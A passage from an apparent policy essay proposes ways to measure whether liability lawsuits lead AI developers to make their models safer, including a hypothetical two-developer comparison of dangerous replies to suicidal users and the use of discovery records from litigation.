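None of these studies measured anything like alignment work. Viscusi and Moore's 15% figure covers all kinds of research, and a patented change to an implant may make it safer, cheaper or just different. At OpenAI, liability appears to have sped up work on a known failure, but no public evidence shows that it led anyone to look for new methods.

A better study would borrow Galasso and Luo's method. Suppose researchers could test old and new versions of models from two developers, only one of which faces suits over suicide. At the sued developer, the rate of dangerous replies to suicidal users falls from 20% to 8%, while translation mistakes, which nobody sues over, fall from 20% to 14%, so dangerous replies fall by six points more. At the other developer, dangerous replies fall from 20% to 13% and translation mistakes from 20% to 16%, so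 dangerous replies fall by three points more. The lawsuits would then account for about three points of the improvement at the sued developer, provided nothing else affected the two developers differently. If the lawsuits also frightened the second developer, as the suits against DuPont frightened other suppliers, the true effect would be larger.

Comparing countries is less promising. Developers usually run the same weights in Europe and America. If the EU's new liability rules lead a developer to retrain its model, Americans will get the safer version too, and researchers will have no unaffected group for comparison. Age checks and parental controls can differ by country, so comparing countries would detect these restrictions much more easily than changes in training.

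Researchers would also need to know what developers spent on each safety project and when they approved it. Discovery in lawsuits may supply some of this. It gave the states Meta's internal research, which helped them build their case, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The ChatGPT cases could produce similar records about the October 2025 update. If OpenAI approved the extra training in July, before the Raines sued, their suit did not cause it. A September memo citing the suit as the reason for the training would be the best evidence so far that a lawsuit changed a model's weights.
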